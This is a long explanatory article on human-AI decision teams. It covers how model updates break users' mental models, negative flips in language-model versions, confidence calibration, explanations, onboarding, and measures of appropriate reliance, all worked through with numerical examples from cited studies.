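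If the old classifier correctly classified 70% of patients, a successor that misclassified 60% of those patients could be correct for at most 58% of all patients. AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks cases, whereas compatibility also depends on the cut-off that turns a ranking into a yes-or-no answer. Some of these updates may therefore have made the classifier's answers less accurate even though its ranking improved. Going from 200 training examples to 5,000 is also a bigger change than many routine updates.

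### Penalising new errors

Standard training takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a term for this, which they call dissonance. If L is the usual log-loss on a case, the new loss is

L_c = L + λD,

where D equals L if the old version got the case right and 0 if it did not. With λ = 2, an error on one of the old version's successes counts three times as much as any other error. With λ = 0, training works as usual.

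As the researchers raised λ, compatibility at first improved with little loss in AUC. Further gains reduced AUC more, and a highly compatible classifier could be clearly weaker. They also tried training the new version to match the old version's probabilities. This worked less well because the new version also reproduced the old one's badly calibrated confidence.

In the doctor's case, compatibility would be worth some loss of AI accuracy. Suppose the developer could offer her a fully compatible AI that is 83% accurate instead of the incompatible one that is 85% accurate. The team's accuracy would stay at 97.0% with her old habits and reach 97.45% after complete relearning. With the incompatible AI, it would first fall to 89.0% and eventually end up 0.3 points higher than with the compatible one. If she relearned after 300 cases, the team would need another 8,000 to make up for the extra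 errors.

Later researchers have developed other methods. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes work that caps the share of the old model's successes an update may lose, and other work that keeps the old model running alongside the new one and chooses between their answers case by case. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites a 2024 method that interpolates between models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to avoid new errors while keeping most of the improvement.

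### When compatibility matters less

Preserving an older model's correct answers can slow improvement, and some of those answers are not worth preserving. A classifier trained on 200 examples gets many cases right by luck, with no pattern a user could have noticed. The compatibility score includes these answers, so a developer who maximises it may give up accuracy to preserve answers that nobody had learned to trust.

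Users may relearn quickly. If the doctor noticed the change after 30 cases instead of 300, she would make only 2.4 extra mistakes and would recover in 320 cases. Marvin's players adapted within the game, but a doctor gets slower feedback and will make many more decisions with an outdated mental model. Frequent updates make the problem worse because the next update may arrive before she has learned the last one.

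New users have no habits for an update to disrupt. If they begin by accepting all of the AI's answers, the update immediately raises their accuracy from 80% to 85%, while experienced users' accuracy falls from 97.0% to 89.0%. The gain and the loss cancel out when new users handle about 62% of cases. A developer whose product is growing fast therefore has less reason to give up accuracy for compatibility than a hospital whose staff have used the same system for years.

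Developers could instead explain each update to users. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is difficult because experts have little time for repeated training, an update can change a great many cases, and developers often cannot summarise the changes in terms people understand. Compatible updates would still help, because they leave less to explain.

### New versions of language models

A negative flip is a task that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate, as a share of the old version's successes, is 1 minus the compatibility score. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured negative flips in openly available models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Five updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points, but each also caused some negative flips. On HumanEval,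 a set of 164 programming tasks, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 of the tasks included in the comparison, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of these, so each update lost at least 8% of the old successes.

Some of the flips would surprise a user. In one problem, a teacher has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly gave the teacher's weekly income as $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, the result of counting the weekday classes for only one day.

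Sheng and Lu looked for signals that predict flips, where the new model fails a request that the old one handled correctly. On multiple-choice questions, flips were more common where the old model had been unsure. On HumanEval, the old model's confidence predicted flips little better than chance, and no signal worked for every task and update. They also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Gains were limited because the old model also fails some requests that the new one handles correctly. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so the 1.8-point figure is probably optimistic.

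These were small models, released between 2023 and 2025 and tested without an extended reasoning phase, so the rates may not apply to current frontier models. The models were also run with a setting that makes their answers reproducible. But if a user's chatbot varies its answers, she cannot tell from one failure whether an update broke something or she was unlucky.

People who use language models also learn how to phrase requests, and an update can make what they learned less reliable. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined systems in which a language model judges whether documents are relevant to a search query. Small updates within one generation could be fairly stable, but for nearly all model families one standard prompt led to many more regressions than another. The same update may therefore affect two people with the same task very differently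 if they use different prompts.

### Do users notice?

A user who doesn't know that the AI has changed has little reason to question her habits. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 participants to identify people in American Civil War photographs using face recognition. In each of eight rounds, the researchers secretly assigned either a model from 2017 or one from 2021. The 2017 model returned an average of 378 possible matches, and the 2021 model returned an average of 20.

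Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed since the previous round only 49% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of the rounds with a new model and 62% of the rounds without one. The photograph usually changed between rounds too, which probably made it hard to distinguish the effect of a new model from that of a new photograph. Participants still rated the newer model as more accurate, so they responded to its quality without recognising the change.

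With the newer model, participants found more of the true matches in the search results (63%, compared with 56% for the older model) but were no better at avoiding false matches. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but their measure leaves out true matches that the model failed to retrieve. In a separate test, the newer model retrieved 76% of true matches and the older one 54%. Multiplying these figures gives a very rough estimate that people would find 48% of all true matches with the newer model and 30% with the older one. Because the models switched at random, participants had little chance to form habits that an update could break.

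Even users who know about an update may misunderstand it. The same researchers asked ten regular users of a photo-identification website to compare the two models for two weeks. The users chose the newer model for 54 photographs, the older one for 27 and both for 19. They had conflicting theories about how the models differed, and one user thought the older model was slower, although both took the same time.

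Showing people where two versions of an AI differ can help them choose the better one. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an AI agent that collected coloured balls on a grid, and most then chose between the old agent and an updated one. When the update had made the agent worse overall, people who watched both versions on the board where they had just corrected the agent chose the better version 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who watched them on a board where the versions' scores differed most. The researchers could find such a board because they knew the correct scoring rule, which developers of general-purpose language models usually lack.

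### When a hosted model changes

Users often cannot refuse an update to a model that runs on the provider's computers. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared Reddit posts about AI models before and after new releases. After GPT-5's release, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5. People complained about broken writing and coding routines and about losing a familiar companion. Sentiment partly recovered with GPT-5.1. Users do not dislike every update, however. After Anthropic released Claude 4, the share of negative posts about its models fell by 10.5 points.

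Some complaints about GPT-5 describe the loss of a mental model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses posts by users who felt they had lost a trusted collaborator they had carefully tuned to their work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) finds that part of GPT-4o's value to users had developed through long use.

Such posts cannot show whether anyone's decisions got worse. Reddit users are unusually engaged, and people may miss a model's manner as much as its accuracy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that, to its authors' knowledge, no published study had measured whether the users' claims about the models were true. Sheng and Lu counted new errors but did not study users, and Bansal and colleagues tested updates on users only in an artificial game. None of these studies followed experienced users of a language model through a real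 update and recorded how often they accepted wrong answers before and after. To isolate the effect of compatibility, such a study would also have to compare updates that are equally accurate but differ in how many previously correct answers they get wrong.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend that providers keep established models available during a transition where possible. In the example with 1,000 cases, the doctor could then continue at 97.0% with the old AI while she tried the new one on cases with known answers. She could switch once she had learned where the new one errs.

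## Confidence scores, explanations and training

A doctor can learn an AI's error boundary from experience, but she can also get help. The AI can display its confidence in each recommendation or explain how it reached the recommendation, and the hospital can teach her in advance which patients the AI tends to get wrong. These aids improve the team's decisions only if they help her reject bad advice without rejecting too much good advice.

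### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, and discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A confidence score can have one without the other.

Suppose a classifier classifies 240 of 300 patients correctly, or 80%. A doctor working alone would classify 75% correctly, whichever of the patients she saw. The table compares three ways the classifier could state its confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of patients at each confidence level. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

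| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Team accuracy if she takes the scores literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for everyone | 0 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 90% for 200 patients (180 right), 60% for 100 (60 right) | 0 | 0.71 | 85% |
| 98% for the same 200 patients, 80% for the same 100 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 80% |

The first score is perfectly calibrated but gives her no reason to treat any patient differently, so she accepts every recommendation. With the second, she overrides the classifier for the 100 doubtful patients and gets 75 of them right instead of 60. The third separates the patients equally well but overstates the classifier's accuracy. It shows 80% for the doubtful patients, which is higher than her own 75%, so she accepts those recommendations too. If she learned from experience that "80%" means 60%, she could reach 85% with this score as well. Good discrimination therefore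 makes a gain possible, and good calibration lets her achieve it without first learning what the scores mean.

The example also assumes that she is as accurate with the doubtful patients as with the rest. An experiment on income prediction shows what can happen when people and the AI find the same cases hard.

### When a person cannot do better than a doubtful AI

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. They made their own prediction before choosing between it and the AI's. Half the participants saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers chose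 equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%.

The scores changed people's behaviour in the intended direction. Participants who saw them relied on the AI more when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to rely on it less when its confidence was below 60%. Those without scores relied on it about equally at every confidence level. The scores had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to delegate a case to the AI without seeing its prediction.

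Yet the scores did not make the final decisions significantly more accurate. The AI was right 75% of the time and participants alone were right 65% of the time, and participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. When the AI's confidence was high, participants already agreed with it in most cases, so they had little to gain from relying on it more. When its confidence was low, their own predictions were no better than the AI's.

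Participants would on average have done best by always taking the AI's answer. When two partners disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose that, on 100 doubtful cases, the AI is right about 56 and a person about 50, and they disagree on 40. The AI must then be right in 23 of the disagreements and the person in 17. Someone who is right only half the time should therefore accept advice given with 56% confidence, even though that figure sounds like a warning. Zhang and colleagues say the scores improved trust calibration. To rely on the AI appropriately, participants also needed to know their own accuracy on the doubtful cases.

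The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI by hiding marital status, the most informative fact, from it and telling them so. This made no significant difference to how much participants relied on the AI. The advantage was probably too small to matter, since the AI's accuracy on ordinary test cases fell only from 84% to 83% without marital status. Each of the eight conditions also had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

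People can use confidence scores sensibly when they do have something to add. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* asked participants to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. When describing how they had used the AI, 24 participants mentioned a specific confidence level above which they tended to accept its advice. These levels averaged 83% for beer and 89% for books. If deciding alone takes no extra time or effort, the best cut-off equals the person's own accuracy, which pilot studies had put at 87% for beer and 85% for books. The averages were therefore about right, although individual cut-offs went as low as 65%.

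### What language models convey in words

Most users of a language model never see a confidence score, so they have to judge an answer from its wording, even though the model's internal probabilities may contain much information about whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches the user.

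They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, two older language models, on multiple-choice questions from subjects such as physics and history, and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia questions. For multiple-choice questions, they measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". In the first round of experiments, 122 people read the models' answers with their ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

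| Model | Discrimination by the model's internal confidence | Discrimination by people who read its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People could barely tell the models' right answers from wrong ones, scoring close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. With GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 0.29, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

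The overestimation may partly reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions so that the models had low confidence on many of them, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who expected the accuracy a model achieves on a more typical mix of questions could easily have been too optimistic. The selection explains the poor discrimination less well, because a mixture of high-confidence and low-confidence answers should make it easier to tell the two apart.

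In the second round, the researchers varied the explanations' length and opening phrase, which was "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34, while the shortest kind gave only the answer and the phrase. The phrases strongly affected the 179 participants, who were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more certainty. Participants were also more confident when the explanation was longer, but length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation beyond the phrase.

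Both figures are low partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately used each phrase regardless of the model's confidence, so "I am not sure" might accompany an answer in which the model's internal confidence was very high. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, they kept only the judgments in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination were clearly better than with ordinary explanations.

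This is good evidence that accurate wording can help people judge an answer, but it comes from a simulation in which no participant used a model whose wording was consistently reliable. Such a model might have had a larger effect once people learned to depend on it. A chatbot would also need to estimate its confidence before wording the explanation. The researchers did this by prompting the model twice.

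In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers. In the matching subset, their judgments of the model's answers improved, but the accuracy of their own answers did not. They had little knowledge of their own to rely on. Across these experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. As in the income experiment, participants needed a better alternative as well as a warning. The same warning could help much more if the user can look things up or ask an expert.

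Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a model's explanations sound surer than its probabilities justify. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people prefer long, detailed ones. A model also writes its explanation after committing to an answer, so the explanation may simply be the text that best fits that answer. They did not test either idea in their experiment.

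### Explanations and blind acceptance

Explanations, by contrast, are supposed to help people check the AI's reasoning. A doctor who can see which facts led the classifier to its recommendation may notice that it relied on something irrelevant or overlooked something important. Many studies have found that people make more accurate decisions when an AI explains its recommendations, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* points out that in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than the team, so people would have done better still by accepting every recommendation.

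When an AI is much more accurate than its users, an explanation that merely persuades can look helpful. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy and the AI with 87%. If an explanation persuades people to take the AI's answer instead of their own in ten randomly chosen cases, they will get 3.6 more right on average. But if the AI is right 84% of the time and people 82%, the same persuasion adds only 0.2 correct answers. A fair test of whether explanations help people recognise errors therefore needs an AI that is about as accurate as its users.

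The researchers ran such a test with 1,626 people. Besides the beer and book reviews, they used logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). They chose the examples so that the AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, close to what people achieved alone. About 100 people took part in each condition. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the interface highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For logic questions, it showed a short argument written by a researcher. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and another for high overall accuracy. On the reviews, they could not earn the second bonus just by copying the AI.

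People shown only the AI's confidence score judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people working without the AI and 84% for the AI alone. Accuracy was 88% when highlighted words were added, and none of the explanations significantly improved on confidence scores alone in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

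Book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was wrong. People working alone could easily spot most of the AI's errors on these reviews. The researchers suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less, despite the persuasive effect of the explanations.

Explanations could also add little to the confidence scores. The AI made eight errors on the 50 beer reviews, seven of them among the 25 where it was least confident. Suppose someone accepted its answers to the other 25, of which 24 were right, and judged the doubtful half herself with her usual accuracy of 82%. She would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 reviews right, or 89%, which is what participants achieved with confidence scores alone. To improve on this, an explanation would have to help her catch the one confident error or judge the doubtful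 reviews more accurately.

The researchers tried adaptive explanations. When the AI's confidence was high, the interface highlighted only evidence for its answer. When its confidence was lower, the interface also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer. People then agreed with the AI less often on the low-confidence reviews, as intended, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. The AI was still right on about 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so disagreeing more often across all of them would have lost more correct answers than it gained. To improve accuracy, people had to identify the reviews the AI got wrong, which were only about seven of the 25.

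Replacing the AI's highlights with phrases chosen by a researcher did not improve accuracy either, although people liked them. For beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations with these phrases called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Usefulness ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation improves decisions. Some participants said the highlights let them skim the reviews, so explanations may have saved time, but the researchers did not analyse this.

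Smaller experiments had similar results. Zhang and colleagues gave nine further participants a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the AI's income prediction. They hoped that participants would recognize an uncertain prediction because no fact stood out on the chart. But the participants relied on the AI about equally at every level of confidence, as did people who saw no chart. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions, saw an AI's answers and then saw its explanations. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answers and 48.8% after seeing the explanations, while their confidence rose during the experiment. The reported statistics suggest that only about 27 people took part.

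### When checking is cheaper than solving

Some explanations do let people recognise errors. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a team's decisions to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that whether it faithfully describes the AI's reasoning is largely irrelevant.

Fok and Weld's clearest example is a maze. The AI reports whether a path connects the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user can only trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much faster than searching for a path. They compare this to a well-known class of computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

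The saving is easy to calculate. Let S be the time it takes to solve a maze, C the time to check the AI's path, and q the share of mazes for which the path is right. If the user checks every path and solves the maze herself whenever the check fails, she spends

C + (1 − q)S

per maze on average. This is less than S whenever C is below qS. With S = 60 seconds, C = 10 seconds and q = 0.7, she spends 28 seconds per maze instead of 60. If her checks are reliable, she accepts none of the AI's errors. The AI can therefore be useful even if it is less accurate than she is, and she does not need a mental model of when it errs.

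Highlighted words in a review save much less effort, because a reader has to read the rest of the review to find out whether they give a fair impression, and by then she has done the whole task. A doctor is worse off, because even a complete list of the facts behind the classifier's prediction cannot show her today whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Even in the maze, a path that crosses a wall shows only that the explanation is wrong, since there may still be another path.

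Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the team outperformed both the person and the AI. The team did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well with the AI's recommendations and confidence alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. Their judgments of team performance are also open to dispute. They count a quiz study by Feng and Boyd-Graber as one of the five successes, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which Weld co-wrote, lists it among studies where the team did not outperform the AI.

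Explanations can also improve a user's mental model over time, which helps even when they don't let the user verify a prediction. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* mentions a medical model that had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Experts who saw the model's overall logic suspected that this pattern was spurious. A doctor who knows about it can be careful with the model's predictions for asthmatic patients, even if she can't tell whether a particular one is right. The StarCraft players also needed explanations, along with a tutorial, before they understood when their AI would fail.

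The wider evidence on ways to improve reliance is mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance directly. Interventions improved it in seven, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the experiments used novices, who often lack the knowledge to correct an AI even when they doubt it.

### Teaching users where an AI fails

Instead of explaining each recommendation, a hospital can train its doctors before they start using a classifier. This kind of training, often called onboarding, tries to give users in an hour the mental model that they would otherwise build over months:

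1. The developer runs the AI on past cases with known outcomes.
2. A program searches for groups of similar cases where users are likely to rely on the AI too much or too little.
3. The developer describes each group with typical examples or a written rule.
4. Users practise on these cases and find out whether they were right to accept or override.

In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) used selected examples to teach crowd workers when to rely on a classifier. Workers who drew the right lessons from the examples performed better. In a 2023 paper, Mozannar and other colleagues instead used a language model to describe each group of examples in a sentence.

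An example can convey a pattern that is hard to put into words, but the user has to guess how far the pattern extends. She may apply it too narrowly, like the assembly-line player who at first distrusted Marvin only on small red circles. A rule specifies which cases it covers, but it is useful only if she can recognise them.

As in the comparison of two classifiers, the possible gain depends on the size of the group and on how much more accurate the doctor is than the classifier within it. Suppose the group contains 10% of patients, and the classifier is correct for half of them and the doctor for 75%. Teaching her to override the classifier for these patients adds 0.10 × 0.25, or 2.5 percentage points, to the team's accuracy, which is one more correct decision in 40. The gain is smaller if she already distrusted the classifier for some of them.

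The search can also find groups where the classifier only appears to be weak. Suppose the hospital has tested the classifier on only 80 patients, each described by ten yes-or-no features. There are 180 ways to define a group by two of these features, and a typical group contains about 20 patients. If the classifier errs at random on 20% of patients, the chance that it gets at least half of a given group of 20 wrong is about 0.26%. But with 180 groups to search, the program will on average find about 0.5 groups this bad by chance. A doctor who learned to distrust the classifier on such a group would override good advice. The developer should therefore check each group on new patients before teaching doctors about it.

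Accurate information about an AI's errors does not guarantee better reliance, as Narayanan and Feigh found in their storm-relief task. Onboarding is more likely to help if it teaches users to recognise when the AI is wrong and gives them practice in responding, which the explanation in that task did not do. Users may need to repeat the onboarding after each update.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

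Users may know that an AI makes mistakes and still accept its advice without much thought. Designers can make this harder by asking users to decide first, making them wait for the advice or showing it only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls such measures cognitive forcing functions. It reports that they reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

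One reason to make people decide first is anchoring, the tendency to rely heavily on the first information one receives. In the review tasks, the AI's recommendation and highlights appeared with the text, which made it hard to form an independent opinion. For the logic questions, the researchers placed the AI's advice in a separate panel, and participants more often reported solving the problem first, then using the AI to check their answer.

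Deciding before seeing the AI's advice takes longer, because the user has to do the whole task even when the advice is good. It can also make her reluctant to change her mind. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point of initial confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of participants adopting conflicting advice. Their final answers were right about half the time, although the researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If the AI did equally well on these questions, participants rejected much good advice. This result does not show that committing to an answer caused the reluctance, because confident people may have had better reasons to keep their answers.

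Making a decision before seeing the AI's prediction also does not give people knowledge they lack. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, all participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's and had to spend at least ten seconds on each case. The confidence scores still did not help them make better decisions.

A designer could reduce the extra work by asking for an independent decision only when the AI is unsure. People would then have decided first on half of the beer reviews, including seven of the eight that the AI got wrong. The eighth would have been harder to catch because the AI's high confidence would have given people less reason to look closely.

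### Understanding the system and catching its errors

Training can also teach users how a system works, in the hope that they will supervise it better. Rismani and colleagues tested this in their cover-letter experiment, where users who had learned how the writing assistant worked left more grammatical errors in their letters. This result seems to contradict the idea that a better mental model improves oversight.

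The assistant offered up to five suggestions at a time, two of which each contained one deliberate error. Choosing at random would therefore produce a flawed suggestion about 40% of the time. Of the suggestions participants accepted, 15% were flawed in the group that had learned only how to use the assistant and 23% in the group that had also learned how it worked, so both groups avoided many of the errors. In a 300-word letter, these rates amount to about 1.8 and 3.3 flawed suggestions.

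The second group did understand the system better: 79% knew that the assistant filtered the language model's suggestions before displaying them, compared with 21% of the first group. The video improved their structural mental model, but they learned nothing from it about the assistant's error boundary, that is, when its suggestions were likely to contain errors. The experiment is evidence against the claim that any improvement in a mental model improves oversight. It does not test whether people supervise an AI better when they know where it fails.

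Lack of knowledge is also unlikely to explain why participants accepted errors. Grammatical mistakes are fairly easy to check, and participants in both groups said in interviews that they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions. The groups must have differed in how carefully they read each suggestion or how much they cared about the mistakes. Rismani and colleagues suggest too much trust as a possible cause, but also that participants who knew how the assistant worked may have paid more attention to content than to grammar. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, clarity and tone.

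Another possible explanation is the length of the videos. The one that explained how the assistant worked lasted almost nine minutes, and the other lasted four. Afterwards, everyone who watched the short video correctly rejected the statement that the assistant did not rely on AI, but only 79% of those who watched the long one did. The researchers think some people overlooked the word "not", perhaps partly because the video was longer. If the long video made participants less attentive, they may also have read the assistant's suggestions less carefully.

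With 24 people in each group, chance differences between the groups could also have affected the results. Two-thirds of the first group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the second. When the researchers took native language into account, the difference in accepted errors per word was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.073). The comparison of accepted suggestions was also exploratory, and the difference in the eight-person pilot was in the opposite direction. A stronger test would compare videos of equal length, one about how the assistant works and the other about the errors it tends to make.

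## Whether human-AI teams beat their better member

A hospital can compare a doctor who uses a classifier with the same doctor working alone, or with either the doctor or the classifier alone, whichever does better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls a gain over the person alone "human augmentation" and a gain over both partners "human-AI synergy", also called complementarity.

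### One team, two verdicts

In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified fake hotel reviews and classified pictures of birds. The interface and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks. In some cases participants also saw how accurate the AI was on that type of item.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Gain over the person | Gain over the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
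| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

Anyone who looked only at the gain over the person would think the hotel-review team was the more successful one.

People could have reached 69% on the hotel reviews without knowing anything about when the AI errs. A person who takes the AI's answer in a random 78% of their disagreements will get 55 + 0.78 × 18, or about 69%, of the reviews right. Random switching cannot explain the bird result, because it always leaves the team's accuracy between those of the two partners. Participants in the bird task must have done something better, such as accepting the AI's answer mainly where they were unsure.

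The right comparison for a team depends on the available alternatives. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, the hospital needs to know whether she decides better with the classifier than without it. If the classifier could decide alone, using a team that performs worse than the classifier reduces accuracy and wastes the doctor's time.

### Answers before and after advice

Accuracy shows how well a team did, but not how the person used the advice. To find out, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two rates:

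- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

Suppose a doctor and a classifier assess 100 patients, and the doctor never changes an answer that the classifier agrees with.

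| First answers | Patients | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 40 |
| Doctor wrong, classifier right | 30 | 21 |
| Doctor right, classifier wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 21/30, or 0.70, and her relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40. Alone, she would be right for 60 patients and the classifier for 70. Together they are right for 69, so the team does better than she would alone (augmentation) but not better than both members (complementarity). The team is right for one fewer patient than the classifier because she corrects 8 of the classifier's errors but rejects its correct advice 9 times.

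An older method counts it as over-reliance whenever a person accepts a wrong recommendation. By that method, the doctor over-relied on the classifier for 22 of the 30 patients it got wrong. But for 10 of those 22, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out because nobody can tell whether she was following the classifier or keeping to her own diagnosis. They also see an ethical difference between an AI that leads someone to abandon a correct diagnosis and one that repeats a mistake she had already made.

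Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older method and ten used the relative rates. The other two examined whether the AI's influence on the final decision was beneficial or harmful. Over-reliance figures from different experiments are therefore often not comparable. Most of the experiments also made people answer before they saw any advice. Deciding first can reduce over-reliance, so these experiments may underestimate how much people over-rely when they see the advice from the start.

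Each relative rate can mislead when read alone. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge 16 hotel reviews, chosen so that the AI was right about half of them. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 0.72 and relative AI reliance was 0.30, which means participants switched to the AI's answer in 28% of the cases where switching was a mistake and in 30% of the cases where it was correct. Schemmer and colleagues conclude from the first figure that participants could recognise wrong advice quite well, but participants mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was good or bad.

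The two rates add up to 1 if a person's switching has nothing to do with whether the AI is right. The sum was 1.01 for these participants, and it is 1.10 for the doctor in the example. When the interface highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, the rates were 0.39 and 0.69, a sum of 1.08. These explanations may therefore have helped a little, but the participants still did not achieve complementarity.

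A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at correcting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to the paper, these results don't show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. If an AI is usually right, people will score higher just by accepting more of its advice.

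### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

The usual definitions can lead to contradictory conclusions about how much the same person should follow an AI. The doctor and the classifier together were right about 69 patients, and the classifier alone was right about 70, which suggests that she should have followed it more. But she made 12 mistakes by accepting bad advice and 9 by rejecting good advice, which suggests that she should have followed it less. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) find this contradiction in published experiments and resolve it by separating how often a person follows the AI from which cases she follows it on.

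The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person takes the AI's answer. The doctor disagreed with the classifier about 50 patients and took its answer for 33, so her reliance level was 66%. Suppose she could have sorted these patients into two kinds.

| Disagreements about | Patients | Classifier right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with one illness | 30 | 24 | 6 |
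| Patients with several illnesses | 20 | 6 | 14 |

Her best policy is to accept the classifier's answer for patients with one illness and keep her own for the rest. That is a reliance level of 60%, and the team would be right about 78 patients in total. If she kept her actual level of 66% but chose the cases as well as possible, the team would be right about 76.8 on average. Her shortfall of 9 patients therefore has two parts:

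- Reliance loss, from following the classifier slightly too often: 78 − 76.8 = 1.2 patients.
- Discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong cases: 76.8 − 69 = 7.8 patients.

She needs to learn that the classifier is weak on patients with several illnesses. Telling her to trust it less would hardly help. Even if she knew about this weakness, she would not score 1 on either relative rate, because whether a patient has several illnesses predicts the classifier's errors only imperfectly.

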